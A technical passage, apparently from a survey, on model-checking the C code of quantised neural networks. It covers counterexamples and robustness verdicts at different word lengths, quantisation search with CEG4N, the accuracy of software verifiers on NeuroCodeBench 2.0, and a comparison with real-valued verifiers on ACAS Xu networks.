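For the vowel A at 16 bits, the box with side length 20 contains a counterexample, and the study's totals imply that the box with side length 10 is safe. The smallest unsafe radius is therefore between 5 and 10 grey levels, so an attacker needs a change of far less than 80 levels.

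Because the boxes are nested, a counterexample in a smaller box also shows that a larger box is unsafe at the same word length, even if the run on the larger box gives no verdict. ESBMC had already found such a counterexample for six of the 25 vowel runs that ran out of memory.

### Asking for another one, and repairing the network

A single counterexample doesn't reveal whether the network has one weak spot or many. Excluding just that one image achieves little, because the solver can return an almost identical one. It is better to exclude a whole neighbourhood of radius D around the old image:

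```c
int far = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 25; i++)
    if (x[i] < old[i] - D || x[i] > old[i] + D) far = 1;
__ESBMC_assume(far);
```

If the checker now reports success, it has only ruled out counterexamples outside the excluded neighbourhood. Splitting the assertion into four, one for each wrong vowel, and checking them separately can also produce varied examples, and it shows which vowels the network can confuse with A.

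The user can repair the network by adding the counterexamples to the training data with their correct labels and retraining. Retraining or changing the number format changes the function that the device computes, so all earlier proofs no longer apply. The old counterexamples are still useful as tests because running them through the new version takes almost no time. If one still fails, the user doesn't need to run the checker.

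### Coarse changes at 8 bits, faint noise at 32

Sena and colleagues show some vowel counterexamples at three word lengths. The changes are coarse and easy to see at 8 bits, but at 32 bits the checker can return faint noise across the whole image, which a person may not notice.

The step size accounts for much of this. The study gives the 8-bit format as (4, 4), where the smallest change to a pixel is 1/16, or about 16 grey levels. In the 32-bit format (16, 16), the smallest change is about 0.004 grey levels. However, the solver does not minimise the change in either format, so the pictures do not show how small an attack can be.

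The label (4, 4) conflicts with the study's own rule that the vowel network needs at least seven integer bits. Together with (8, 8) and (16, 16), it suggests that the authors split each word in half for these examples. In (4, 4), a neuron value of 53.9 wraps around to about 5.9, so some of the 8-bit counterexamples may be due to overflow. They would still be real on a device with that format, but they would reveal little about the trained weights. With (7, 1), a pixel could only be 0, 0.5 or 1, so the changes would be even coarser.

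Faint 32-bit noise may also be impossible to produce in practice. If the camera delivers 8-bit pixels, a change of 0.004 grey levels never reaches the network, so the harness should pick whole grey levels and convert them as the device does.

### Verdicts that change with the word length

Sena and colleagues also checked all 27 iris properties at every word length from 6 to 32 bits. The number of unsafe properties does not fall steadily as the words get longer:

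| Word length | Unsafe iris properties, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| 6 bits | 0 |
| 7 bits | 8 |
| 8 and 9 bits | 4 |
| 10 bits | 5 |
| 11 bits | 4 |
| 12 to 31 bits | 3 |
| 32 bits | 2 |

The verdict on a single property can switch several times as the number of bits increases. The 40 per cent box around *Iris versicolor* is unsafe at 7 bits, safe at 8, unsafe from 9 to 11, and safe from 12. For the vowels, the box of side 20 around A is safe up to 13 bits and unsafe at 14, while a box of the same size around U is unsafe only at 9 and 11 bits. Sena and colleagues suggest that these properties are close to the limit of the network's robustness, where any small change in the arithmetic can reverse the verdict.

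Song and colleagues summarise these experiments as showing no relevant variation in safety between formats. That is a fair description for word lengths of 14 bits or more, where only one of the 52 iris and vowel properties has both safe and unsafe verdicts, but 16 of them do at shorter word lengths.

The perfect score at 6 bits is the least trustworthy result in the table. The iris network needs six integer bits, so a 6-bit word has no fractional bits. Weights become whole numbers, and tanh can only return −1, 0 or 1. If the conversion truncates, every measurement below 1 becomes 0, and nearly all flowers give the network the same input. A network that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust to small changes in its input but useless as a classifier.

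A constant answer can't explain the whole result, though. According to the study, its assertions require the correct species to score highest, and one answer cannot be correct for three species. Either the 6-bit network still distinguishes the centres of the boxes, perhaps because the conversion rounds to nearest, or the harness compared the result with the network's own answer at the centre. Measuring the 6-bit network's accuracy on the 150 flowers would help decide between these explanations. Researchers should always report the accuracy of the same quantised network alongside a robustness verdict.

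The one exception among the longer word lengths, the 50 per cent box around *Iris setosa*, is also odd because it is safe at 6 and 7 bits, unsafe at every length from 8 to 31, and safe again at 32. With six integer bits, the formats for 31 and 32 bits have steps of about 0.00000003 and 0.000000015. A rounding difference this small can reverse the verdict only if every 31-bit counterexample depends on it. Running the 31-bit counterexample through the 32-bit program would be an obvious test, and if it violates the property there too, the "safe" verdict is wrong.

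### Robustness is not monotone in the number of bits

Giacobbe and colleagues had reported the same irregularity a year earlier, on a larger network and with a comparison to exact arithmetic. A small calculation shows how it arises. Suppose two neurons have the exact values 1/4 and 1/8, the next neuron subtracts the second from the first, and the result must not exceed 0.2:

| Fractional bits | First value, truncated | Second value, truncated | Difference | At most 0.2? |
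|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | no |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | yes |

The second bit makes the first value exact but leaves the second wrong, so the errors no longer cancel. Giacobbe and colleagues construct a network with one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs. In one input region it is robust with one or three fractional bits but not with two, and in another it is robust only with two.

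The experiments used a classifier for handwritten digits with 784 inputs, layers of 64, 32 and 10 neurons, and a ReLU activation capped at 7. The network was trained in floating point, then rounded to word lengths from 6 to 10 bits, with two to six fractional bits. The pixels always kept their original 8 bits, so the counterexamples consist of whole grey levels at every word length.

The team checked the first 300 test images. Each pixel could change by one grey level in the first 200 images and by two in the other 100. Boolector decided the quantised networks, and Reluplex, a real-valued verifier, decided the original. On 56 images at least one method timed out, which leaves 244 for comparison. In numbers of images, calculated from the published percentages, the verdicts differ as follows:

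| Word length | Only the quantised network is vulnerable | Only the real-valued network is vulnerable | Both are vulnerable | Real-valued attack fails on the quantised network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 61 | 8 | 13 | 1 of 13 |
| 7 bits | 16 | 4 | 17 | 1 of 17 |
| 8 bits | 7 | 1 | 20 | 2 of 20 |
| 9 bits | 1 | 1 | 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 10 bits | 1 | 1 | 20 | 4 of 20 |

The first column of counts matters most for safety, because a real-valued verifier would have wrongly classified these images as robust. At 6 bits, it would have been wrong about a quarter of the images. At 9 and 10 bits, it would have been wrong about two of the 244, wrongly classifying one as robust and the other as not robust.

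However, at least 52 of the 61 cases at 6 bits are ordinary misclassifications rather than subtle attacks. The 6-bit network classifies only 73.4 per cent of the images correctly, so it gets 65 wrong even with no pixels changed. The published figures make sense only if these images count as vulnerable. At most 13 of them can be among the images where both networks are vulnerable, which leaves at least 52 among the 61. Real-valued verification fails at 6 bits mainly because rounding has badly damaged the network, which an accuracy test would have shown without a solver.

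The last column shows that an attack on the real-valued network does not always work on the quantised one, even if both are vulnerable. Giacobbe and colleagues conclude from a difference of only two or three images that attacks have to be more targeted at higher precision.

The network needs 7 bits to classify more than 90 per cent of the images correctly, but 9 bits to be both correct and robust on more than 90 per cent. Accuracy alone is therefore not enough to choose a word length that meets the second target. The vulnerable images also differ between word lengths, and some images are robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10.

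The same study includes a property whose counterexample isn't an adversarial example. A second network predicts students' scores in a maths test from their gender, their parents' education, their lunch plan and whether they took a preparation course. The formula contains two copies of the network, one for each of two students who differ only in gender, and asserts that their predicted scores differ by at most β. Any counterexample is such a pair of students. Raising β until the formula becomes unsatisfiable gives the largest possible gap:

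| | 6 bits | 7 bits | 8 bits | 9 bits | 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gap due to gender | 22 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Average test error | 4.46 | 4.14 | 4.37 | 4.38 | 4.59 |

The test error hardly changes and is slightly higher at 10 bits than at 6, but the worst gap shrinks from 22 points to 15, which an average would not have shown. Since all four features have only a few possible values, a loop over all pairs could have found the same numbers. In a C harness, the property needs only two calls to the network function and one assertion.

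### Gradient attacks

Most research on adversarial examples doesn't use solvers. A gradient attack calculates how the network's error changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the error, and repeats this within the permitted box. Each step takes about as much computation as running the network a few times, so an attack on a small network typically takes seconds at most. Boolector's median time on the digit network was 18 minutes at 6 bits and almost nine hours at 10 bits.

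Quantisation makes gradient-based attacks less reliable. A quantised network's output changes in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An attack therefore has to use the gradient of a smooth approximation, and the input it finds may not cause an error in the quantised network.

Giacobbe and colleagues ran IFGSM, the iterative fast gradient sign method, on the same 244 images. They report that it missed about 10 per cent of the vulnerable images at 7 bits. This figure makes the attack look better than it is if, as the numbers suggest, the vulnerable images include those that the network already misclassifies. These require no attack at all. Leaving them out gives:

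| Network | Correct on the original image | Correct and robust | Correct but vulnerable | Missed by the gradient attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 179 | 170 | 9 | 3 |
| 7 bits | 224 | 211 | 13 | 4 |
| 8 bits | 225 | 217 | 8 | 2 |
| 9 bits | 230 | 223 | 7 | 2 |
| 10 bits | 233 | 223 | 10 | 0 |
| Real-valued | 231 | 223 | 8 | 0 |

Between 6 and 9 bits, the attack missed 11 of the 37 cases that required a change to the image. It missed none at 10 bits or on the original network. The sample is small, and a newer attack or more attempts per image might miss fewer, but failed attempts cannot prove that an image is robust, however many there are.

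The two methods work well together because the gradient attack can run first, leaving the model checker only the remaining cases. Any image the attack finds is a genuine counterexample once the deployed code reproduces the failure. The time saved depends on the network. In the standard vowel runs, 53 of 75 properties were unsafe, so a good attack could have settled most of them. On the 8-bit digit network, 217 of 244 images were robust, and each of those still needed a proof.

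### Searching for the fewest bits

Bisection can find the smallest unsafe radius but not the smallest safe word length, because a network that is safe at 8 bits may be unsafe at 9. The formats have to be checked one by one.

Sena and colleagues propose testing a set of properties at several word lengths and choosing the narrowest format in the range where the verdicts have settled, which would be 12 bits for the iris network. Settled verdicts are reassuring but unnecessary, because a device uses only one format. The search can start with the shortest word and stop at the first format that satisfies all the properties and is accurate enough on test data. Without the accuracy requirement, it could stop at the 6-bit iris network.

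Checking every format becomes impractical if each layer can have its own word length. With seven layers and 31 options for each, there are more than 27 billion combinations. Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, therefore let counterexamples guide the search:

1. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates so far, looks for the fewest bits per layer. The quantised network must choose the same class as the original on a stored list of inputs.
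2. ESBMC checks whether the two networks choose the same class for every input in a small box around one sample from each class.
3. If they do not, the counterexample joins the list and the search starts again.

Each new counterexample rules out every candidate that fails on it, so the search does not have to try every candidate. The property being verified is equivalence with the original network, not safety, so in the checked boxes the quantised network gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones.

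CEG4N rounds only the stored weights and biases, which saves memory. The C code still calculates in floating point, so the method's result does not apply to a device that also adds and multiplies in fixed point.

In the first experiments, three and four bits were enough for the two layers of a small iris network, and five aircraft collision avoidance networks needed between 5 and 14 bits per layer. Every completed run succeeded on the first attempt, so ESBMC never returned a counterexample and the experiments did not test the refinement loop. On digit images, the method finished only when all but a few of the 784 pixels were fixed.

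The journal version of 2023 is a harder test. Matos, de Lima Filho and colleagues, in *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement*, tried 27 networks with three box sizes each and allowed 20 minutes per property. They compared ESBMC with NNEQUIV, a specialised tool that passes whole sets of inputs through both networks:

| Data set | Runs | Successful with ESBMC | Successful with NNEQUIV |
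|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Seeds (wheat grains) | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| MNIST (digits) | 27 | 0 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 (colour photographs) | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 27 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 81 | 17 | 33 |

ESBMC succeeded only on networks with at most 15 neurons per hidden layer. On one iris network, the search for bit widths took 11 rounds and ended with 12, 10 and 10 bits for the three layers.

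With NNEQUIV, the same network and box size needed only 4, 2 and 3 bits. The authors attribute this to counterexamples that ESBMC finds and NNEQUIV misses. If both runs used the same boxes, then either the genetic algorithm overlooked the smaller solution or NNEQUIV accepted a network that is not equivalent. Running ESBMC's stored counterexamples through the smaller network would help show which. They already replay each counterexample on both networks before adding it to the list, because NNEQUIV produces many false ones.

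Equivalence in a few small boxes doesn't guarantee accuracy elsewhere. One wheat grain network's accuracy fell from 90.5 to 69.0 per cent, although both verifiers had accepted the network for boxes that allowed each input to change by 0.01. With larger boxes, the search generally had to use more bits, and accuracy was better preserved.

Matos and colleagues also compare CEG4N with GPFQ, a method that rounds weights one neuron at a time while keeping the neuron's output close to the original. The headline result of "up to 163% better accuracy" comes from an iris network that reached 96.7 per cent with CEG4N and 36.7 per cent with GPFQ. On digits, the differences were mostly small, and each method was sometimes more accurate. NNEQUIV found only 8 of 31 GPFQ networks equivalent to their originals. Some of the other 23 were almost as accurate as their originals or more accurate, so a network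 can behave differently from its original without being a worse classifier.

Later work has not removed the size limit. Matos Júnior's (2025) doctoral thesis, *An automated method for neural network quantization refinement*, presents CEG4N and reports its best results on smaller and sparse networks. It still describes larger models as a challenge because of the computing resources that verification requires.

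A genetic algorithm can also miss a solution, so a failed search does not prove that none exists. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) addresses this problem for requirements on approximation error, rather than for safety properties of the device's C code. Its program, QReplace, searches low-bit network designs and calculates lower and upper bounds on their error, so it can classify a design as "certified feasible" or "certified impossible", or leave it unresolved. These bounds could reduce the number of formats to try, but the model checker would still have to examine the one that the device uses.

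## How often software verifiers are right about neural network code

A false "safe" verdict comes with no counterexample to replay, so measuring how often a verifier is wrong requires running it on programs with known answers. Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a collection of such programs for neural network code, and ran eight software verifiers on it. It contains 912 C programs that calculate in 32-bit floating point, 450 of them safe and 462 unsafe. The smallest programs check a single call to a function such as cosine, and the largest contain networks with up to 170,000 parameters.

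All the authors help to develop ESBMC, one of the eight tools. They ran its published competition version unchanged, released the programs and raw results, and report that ESBMC did very badly in some years. But they also wrote the test, so they knew the programs before any other team.

### Where the known answers come from

| Category | Safe | Unsafe | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical functions | 42 | 16 | trying every 32-bit input |
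| Activation functions | 44 | 13 | trying every 32-bit input |
| Single layers | 43 | 43 | construction |
| Hopfield networks | 46 | 34 | construction |
| Networks built from logical formulas | 48 | 48 | construction |
| Polynomial approximation | 48 | 48 | trying every 32-bit input |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 54 | 54 | construction |
| Reinforcement learning | 103 | 193 | real-valued verifiers, replayed counterexamples |
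| Probability density | 22 | 13 | real-valued verifiers, replayed counterexamples |

A function of one 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, few enough to try them all. The polynomial networks also have a single input, so the team ran each of the 16 networks on every 32-bit number between −2 and 3 and found its worst error. They then gave each network six properties that limit the error near that point, three with limits below the true maximum and three with limits above it.

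For the networks built from logical formulas, the correct answer is known in advance. To make a satisfiable formula, the generator picks a solution and then adds only random clauses that the solution satisfies. To make an unsatisfiable one, it starts from "x₁ and not x₁" and repeatedly replaces a clause c with the two clauses "c or x" and "c or not x", which together are equivalent to c. It then converts the formula into a ReLU network, using neurons that act as "and", "or" and "not".

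The architecture of the Lipschitz-bounded networks prevents the output from changing by more than the input does. The output at the centre of a box therefore limits every output in the box, and the safe properties follow from this limit. For the unsafe properties, the team tried 10 million random inputs and set the limit below the largest output it found.

Some answers are less certain than others. For Hopfield networks, which are recurrent networks that repair vectors with wrong signs, the team calculated the extreme outputs from the extreme inputs. This assumes that the outputs never decrease as the inputs grow. Half of these networks use SoftSign, for which the assumption is false in 32-bit arithmetic, so an answer could be wrong if the limit lies within a rounding step of the output. The last two categories come from the neural network competition VNN-COMP. Their 125 safe answers, 28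 per cent of the collection's safe answers, rely on verifiers that ignore rounding.

The first version of the benchmark presented in *NeuroCodeBench* (Manino, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) had 607 programs, ten of which needed corrections. In two of the ten, an input bound had lost its exponent, so no input satisfied the assumptions. One of these two was labelled "unsafe", so a tool that correctly reported it as safe would have lost marks.

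### Why SoftSign goes down

The benchmark's SoftSign program takes two arbitrary finite floats and asserts that the larger input never gives the smaller output. A single addition causes the failure described in the first section, at inputs 15 and roughly 15.000003.

Let u be 2⁻²⁰, the distance between neighbouring 32-bit numbers from 8 to 16. From 16 to 32 the distance is 2u. The function divides x by x + 1, and for x just above 15 the sum lands in the coarser range and may have to round:

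| x | x + 1, exact | x + 1, stored | x divided by the stored sum | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 16 | 0.9375 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + u | 16 + u | 16 | 0.9375 + 1 step | 0.93750006 |
| 15 + 2u | 16 + 2u | 16 + 2u | 0.9375 + 0.125 steps | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3u | 16 + 3u | 16 + 4u | 0.9375 − 0.75 steps | 0.93749994 |
| 15 + 4u | 16 + 4u | 16 + 4u | 0.9375 + 0.25 steps | 0.9375 |

A step here is 2⁻²⁴, the distance between neighbouring results. The sums 16 + u and 16 + 3u both lie exactly halfway between two representable numbers, and under the standard's default rule each rounds to the one whose last bit is 0. For 15 + 3u, this makes the denominator too large by u. The quotient is then three quarters of a step below 0.9375, and the division rounds it to a full step below. In exact arithmetic the function would have risen by about 0.00000001.

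The table also contains a violation between direct neighbours, because the result falls when the input rises from 15 + u to 15 + 2u. A verifier has to model the rounding of both the addition and the division to find either violation.

### Verdicts from eight tools

The team used the verifier versions entered in the 2024 software verification competition, SV-COMP, with the settings each verifier's developers had chosen for it. Each run had 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four cores.

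| Verifier | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 0 | 121 | 420 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 0 | 82 | 715 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 0 | 853 |
| CPAchecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 875 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 0 | 12 | 864 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 898 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 903 |

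On average, a tool gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong verdict on 3 per cent, and no verdict on the rest. Of the 1,018 verdicts the tools gave in total, 225 were wrong, which is more than a fifth.

CBMC has the most correct verdicts, 371, and also the most wrong ones, 121. All of its errors are false alarms, so none of its 66 "safe" verdicts is wrong. It returns a full counterexample with each false alarm, so a user can identify the false alarms by replaying the counterexamples. With replay, CBMC might therefore be more useful than ESBMC on this benchmark. How much more is unclear, because a correct "unsafe" verdict can also come with an invalid counterexample, and Manino and colleagues did not count those. Of the eight tools, only CBMC and ESBMC return full counterexamples, so a user cannot check Pinaka's 82 false alarms by replay.

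PeSCo's ten errors are more dangerous, because each time it reported an unsafe program as safe. It gave only 34 "safe" verdicts, so nearly three in ten were wrong. All ten errors were on networks built from logical formulas, where PeSCo gave no correct verdict.

ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Even if the 162 programs were a random sample, ESBMC's true error rate could still be almost 2 per cent, or about 4 per cent for the 76 proofs alone. Tool developers could also study two thirds of the programs before they submitted their 2024 versions, because those programs were already in the first version of the benchmark.

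The verifiers returned nearly all their wrong verdicts in the first few seconds, while their correct ones were spread over the full 900 seconds, so an early verdict is more likely to be wrong than a later one.

### From a single layer to a whole network

| Category | Programs | Correct, average of eight tools | Wrong, average | CBMC correct (wrong) | ESBMC correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% | 69 (7) | 72 |
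| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% | 23 (33) | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% | 22 (33) | 25 |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 10% | 0% | 55 (0) | 16 |
| Networks built from formulas | 96 | 8% | 4% | 41 (24) | 16 |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 7% | 0% | 45 (0) | 6 |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 6% | 4% | 36 (24) | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% | 80 (0) | 0 |
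| Probability density | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0 (0) | 0 |

The tools' results vary widely around these averages. ESBMC settled 84 per cent of the single layers, which have sizes from 2 to 10. The 3 per cent average for reinforcement learning comes entirely from CBMC, which solved 80 of the 296 programs while the other seven tools solved none. The reinforcement learning networks have two hidden layers of 64 to 256 neurons. Real-valued verifiers had already settled the same properties in exact arithmetic.

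ESBMC began to fail on very small networks. The smallest Lipschitz-bounded networks have about 70 parameters, according to the team's formula, and ESBMC settled 10 of the 18 programs that contain them. On wider Lipschitz-bounded networks it found six counterexamples and no proofs. It did better on the networks built from logical formulas, solving all 12 programs with five logical variables, whose networks have 122 to 322 parameters. This is probably because the weights in these networks are small whole numbers such as −1, 1 and 2, which are easy to multiply by.

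Memory use suggests a bottleneck besides the solver. In the networks built from formulas, ESBMC's memory use first grew with network size, then fell to almost nothing above 6,000 parameters. The authors attribute the drop to runs timing out earlier, during symbolic execution, which takes less memory than solving the formula. If so, a faster solver alone would not help with these larger networks.

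### Exponentials without a definition

Of the 912 programs, 180 call functions from C's math library, `math.h`, such as `expf` and `tanhf`. The IEEE 754 standard recommends that languages provide such functions and round their results correctly, but the C99 standard leaves the accuracy of the whole library to each implementation. The same program can therefore be safe with one library and unsafe with another, and a verifier given only the call must make an assumption about the result.

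CBMC usually lets a call to a mathematical function return any float, or any float in a plausible range, such as −1 to 1 for the cosine. If a program asserts that tanh never decreases, and the only constraint on `tanhf` is that it returns a value between −1 and 1, the solver can assign 0.9 to `tanhf(1)` and 0.1 to `tanhf(2)`. CBMC then reports a violation that no real library produces. Proofs remain valid because the allowed values include the true result, but alarms are unreliable. On the mathematical functions, at least two thirds of CBMC's "unsafe" verdicts were wrong.

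Other tools handle the calls differently. 2LS gives up when the code calls a function on its list of unsupported functions, and CPAchecker stops with an error message. ESBMC replaces some of the calls with C code from MUSL, a small standard library.

The team then added the missing code to the programs, once from MUSL and once from CORE-MATH, a library of correctly rounded functions with formally verified algorithms. The counts of correct and wrong verdicts over all 912 programs were:

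| Verifier | Calls left open | With MUSL | With CORE-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 correct, 121 wrong | 354, 25 | 375, 69 |
| Pinaka | 115 correct, 82 wrong | 123, 5 | 112, 24 |
| ESBMC | 162 correct, 0 wrong | 147, 3 | 131, 0 |
| PeSCo | 49 correct, 10 wrong | 46, 45 | 48, 10 |
| CPAchecker | 37 correct, 0 wrong | 46, 17 | 39, 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 correct, 12 wrong | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2LS | 14 correct, 0 wrong | 0, 0 | 13, 0 |
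| DIVINE | 9 correct, 0 wrong | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

MUSL cut the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka from 203 to 30, although the paper's abstract reports no visible improvement, which is fair for the number of correct verdicts. CORE-MATH helped these two verifiers less. It has no square root, and the team left out its sine and cosine because they need 128-bit arithmetic, which most of the verifiers do not support.

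Most of CBMC's remaining 25 false alarms probably have nothing to do with `math.h`, because 24 of them were on networks built from formulas, which contain only ReLUs. When the team ran those counterexamples, the outputs did not violate the property, so the fault lies elsewhere in the tool.

The extra code hindered ESBMC, and with MUSL it also raised three false alarms that replay exposed, oddly, since ESBMC uses parts of MUSL internally. PeSCo became much less reliable with MUSL, giving 27 wrong "safe" verdicts and 18 false alarms. A few of these apparent errors may be correct verdicts about MUSL's code, because the known answers assume correctly rounded functions, which MUSL does not guarantee. UAutomizer and DIVINE returned "unknown" for all 912 programs once either library was in the file, even if the program never called it.

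A network that reads its activation functions from lookup tables contains none of these calls, so it avoids the whole problem.

### Nine versions of ESBMC

The 2023 benchmark paper tested six verifiers and found many wrong verdicts from all of them. Its programs were then added to SV-COMP in time for the 2024 competition. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes the competition's training phase, in which the organisers run each tool on the tasks and publish the results, and the developers can fix bugs and submit again. After this phase, most of the wrong verdicts on neural network code had disappeared.

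Manino and colleagues also ran ESBMC's competition versions from 2018 to 2026 on the new benchmark:

| Version | Correct "safe" | Correct "unsafe" | Wrong "safe" | Wrong "unsafe" | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 83 | 27 | 10 | 73 | 719 |
| 2019 | 113 | 57 | 34 | 89 | 619 |
| 2020 | 114 | 52 | 34 | 89 | 623 |
| 2021 | 119 | 92 | 34 | 81 | 586 |
| 2022 | 350 | 71 | 234 | 81 | 176 |
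| 2023 | 345 | 91 | 210 | 85 | 181 |
| 2024 | 76 | 86 | 0 | 0 | 750 |
| 2025 | 134 | 97 | 10 | 0 | 671 |
| 2026 | 59 | 55 | 0 | 0 | 798 |

The group traced the jump in 2022 and 2023 to a faulty implementation of k-induction, a technique for proving properties of programs with unlimited loops. The 2022 version reported 584 programs as safe, including 78 per cent of those that were safe and 51 per cent of those that were unsafe, so many of its correct proofs must have been accidental. Nobody noticed the fault until the first version of the benchmark appeared. The 2023 version still gave 295 wrong verdicts. The repaired 2024 version gave none, but the number of correct verdicts fell from 436 to 162.

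The k-induction fault explains only some of the results. The versions from 2019 to 2021 each gave more than 110 wrong verdicts, and the paper names no cause for them. In 2025 correct verdicts rose to 231, but the verifier reported ten unsafe programs as safe. The 2026 version made no errors but solved only 114 programs and timed out on the rest, and no explanation for this has been published either.

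The paper describes this record as constant, though uneven, improvement. The improvement was mainly in reliability, since wrong verdicts fell from 83 in the 2018 version to none in the 2026 version, while correct verdicts rose only from 110 to 114. The wrong proofs of 2025 show that an update can also undo this progress. A user who relies on ESBMC should record which version produced a proof and run a set of programs with known answers after every update.

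### The 2026 competition

Programs from the new benchmark entered SV-COMP 2026 as part of a category for floating-point code. SV-COMP (2026) awarded two points for each proof in this category and one for each correctly reported violation, and deducted points for wrong verdicts. The category's 1,400 tasks were worth up to 2,371 points. ESBMC's k-induction configuration came first with 1,009, ahead of CPAchecker with 824 and UAutomizer with 757. Pinaka ended at −351 and CBMC at −785. Both ran without active support from their developers, so nobody fixed their false alarms during the training phase.

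ESBMC's first place is consistent with its weak result on the 912 programs. According to SV-COMP's *Benchmark Verification Tasks* (2026), the category combines neural networks with seven other groups of floating-point programs, and the published score does not separate them. The category also has only 429 unsafe tasks, fewer than the 462 in NeuroCodeBench 2.0, so the competition cannot have scored the whole benchmark using its published answers. Manino and colleagues examined the neural network programs separately and found that some tools had improved, though far less than after the first version of the benchmark joined the competition.

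### Fixed-point networks and the 2021 proofs

All of these results concern 32-bit floating point. The 2023 paper left quantised networks to future work, and the second version doesn't include any. The tools also ran with settings for general C programs and no preparation specific to neural networks. Sena and colleagues used fixed-point arithmetic, lookup tables, interval bounds and far looser limits on time and memory, each of which should help a run finish. The benchmark therefore probably understates how often a well-prepared fixed-point check gives a verdict, though nobody has measured by how much.

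The 912 programs give less evidence about whether such a verdict is correct, because none of them tests the fixed-point translation that ESBMC's `-fixedbv` option turns on.

The faulty k-induction algorithm almost certainly did not affect the 2021 study. The ESBMC 6.6.0 command line that Sena and colleagues print does not include the k-induction option, so the tool would have run ordinary bounded model checking.

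It is harder to rule out that the older, unexplained errors affected the study. ESBMC's 2021 competition version reported 34 unsafe programs as safe. If the cause was its floating-point encoding, its handling of `math.h` or its competition settings, the study's runs would have avoided it. A fault in shared code, such as the code that simplifies formulas, could have affected them too. Replay supports the study's counterexamples, but the 94 proofs from its standard runs had no comparable check, and the 32-bit proof for the largest *Iris setosa* box is already doubtful. The study's programs are public, so anyone could recheck the proved properties with a current version of ESBMC and a second solver.

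## When another verification method is the better choice

A software model checker verifies the code that runs on the device, but only for small networks. Real-valued verifiers can handle networks thousands of times larger because they ignore the device's rounding. Integer programming models the rounding of a quantised network, but the user has to describe the arithmetic in equations instead of C. The user can also bound how far rounding can move a network's outputs, then rely on a real-valued proof with a margin larger than that bound.

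| Method | Arithmetic it models | Activation functions | What a "safe" verdict covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software model checking | the program's own, with every rounding and overflow | any that C can express | the C program |
| Real-valued verification | exact real numbers | ReLU, and in some tools sigmoid, tanh and others | the mathematical function |
| Integer programming | fixed-point or integer arithmetic | ReLU and other piecewise-linear functions | the arithmetic in the equations |
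| Real-valued proof plus an error bound | both | mostly ReLU | the quantised network, if the margin is large enough |

### The 2021 comparison on 45 aircraft networks

ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its table of manoeuvres is too large to store on board, so researchers compressed it into 45 networks. Each has five inputs that describe the unmanned aircraft and the other aircraft, six layers of 50 ReLU neurons and five output scores. Property 1 requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

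Sena and colleagues checked this property on all 45 networks with ESBMC, Marabou and Neurify. Neurify is a real-valued verifier that computes symbolic intervals and splits a ReLU into its two cases where the bounds are too loose.

| Tool | Networks proved safe | Time-outs | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESBMC, format (28, 4) | 45 | 0 | – |
| Neurify, up to 22 processors | 45 | 0 | faster than ESBMC on most networks |
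| Neurify, one thread | 45 | 0 | slower than ESBMC on 24 networks |
| Marabou | 32 | 13 | considerably slower than ESBMC |

Marabou and Neurify time out least often on property 1, so choosing it did not favour ESBMC. The number format is a bigger problem, because its step of 1/16 means that small weights can become 0. For example, if a neuron has 50 inputs of 1 and every weight is 0.05, its exact sum is 2.5. If the conversion rounds towards zero, every weight becomes 0 and so does the sum.

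The format may also have left very few input combinations to check. In the networks' scaled units, property 1 lets two inputs range from −0.5 to 0.5 and confines the other three to intervals less than 0.1 wide. If the program rounded these scaled inputs to steps of 1/16, the first two could take 17 values each and the others at most two. A loop could try the resulting combinations, at most 2,312, in a fraction of a second. Having so few combinations would also explain why ESBMC's running times hardly varied between the networks, which Sena and colleagues attribute to ESBMC's simplification of the formula.

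All 45 verdicts were "safe", so the comparison doesn't test whether any of the tools would catch a violation. Property 1 only sets an upper limit on one score, and a network that has lost many of its weights may satisfy it more easily than the original. Comparing the advice of the rounded and original networks on ordinary flight data would show how much the format changes that advice. Without that comparison, we know only that ESBMC proved 45 coarse networks safe about as quickly as single-threaded Neurify proved the originals.

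### What real-valued verifiers can do in 2026

Real-valued verifiers have improved a lot since then. The standard ACAS Xu test consists of 186 properties, including these 45. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per property.

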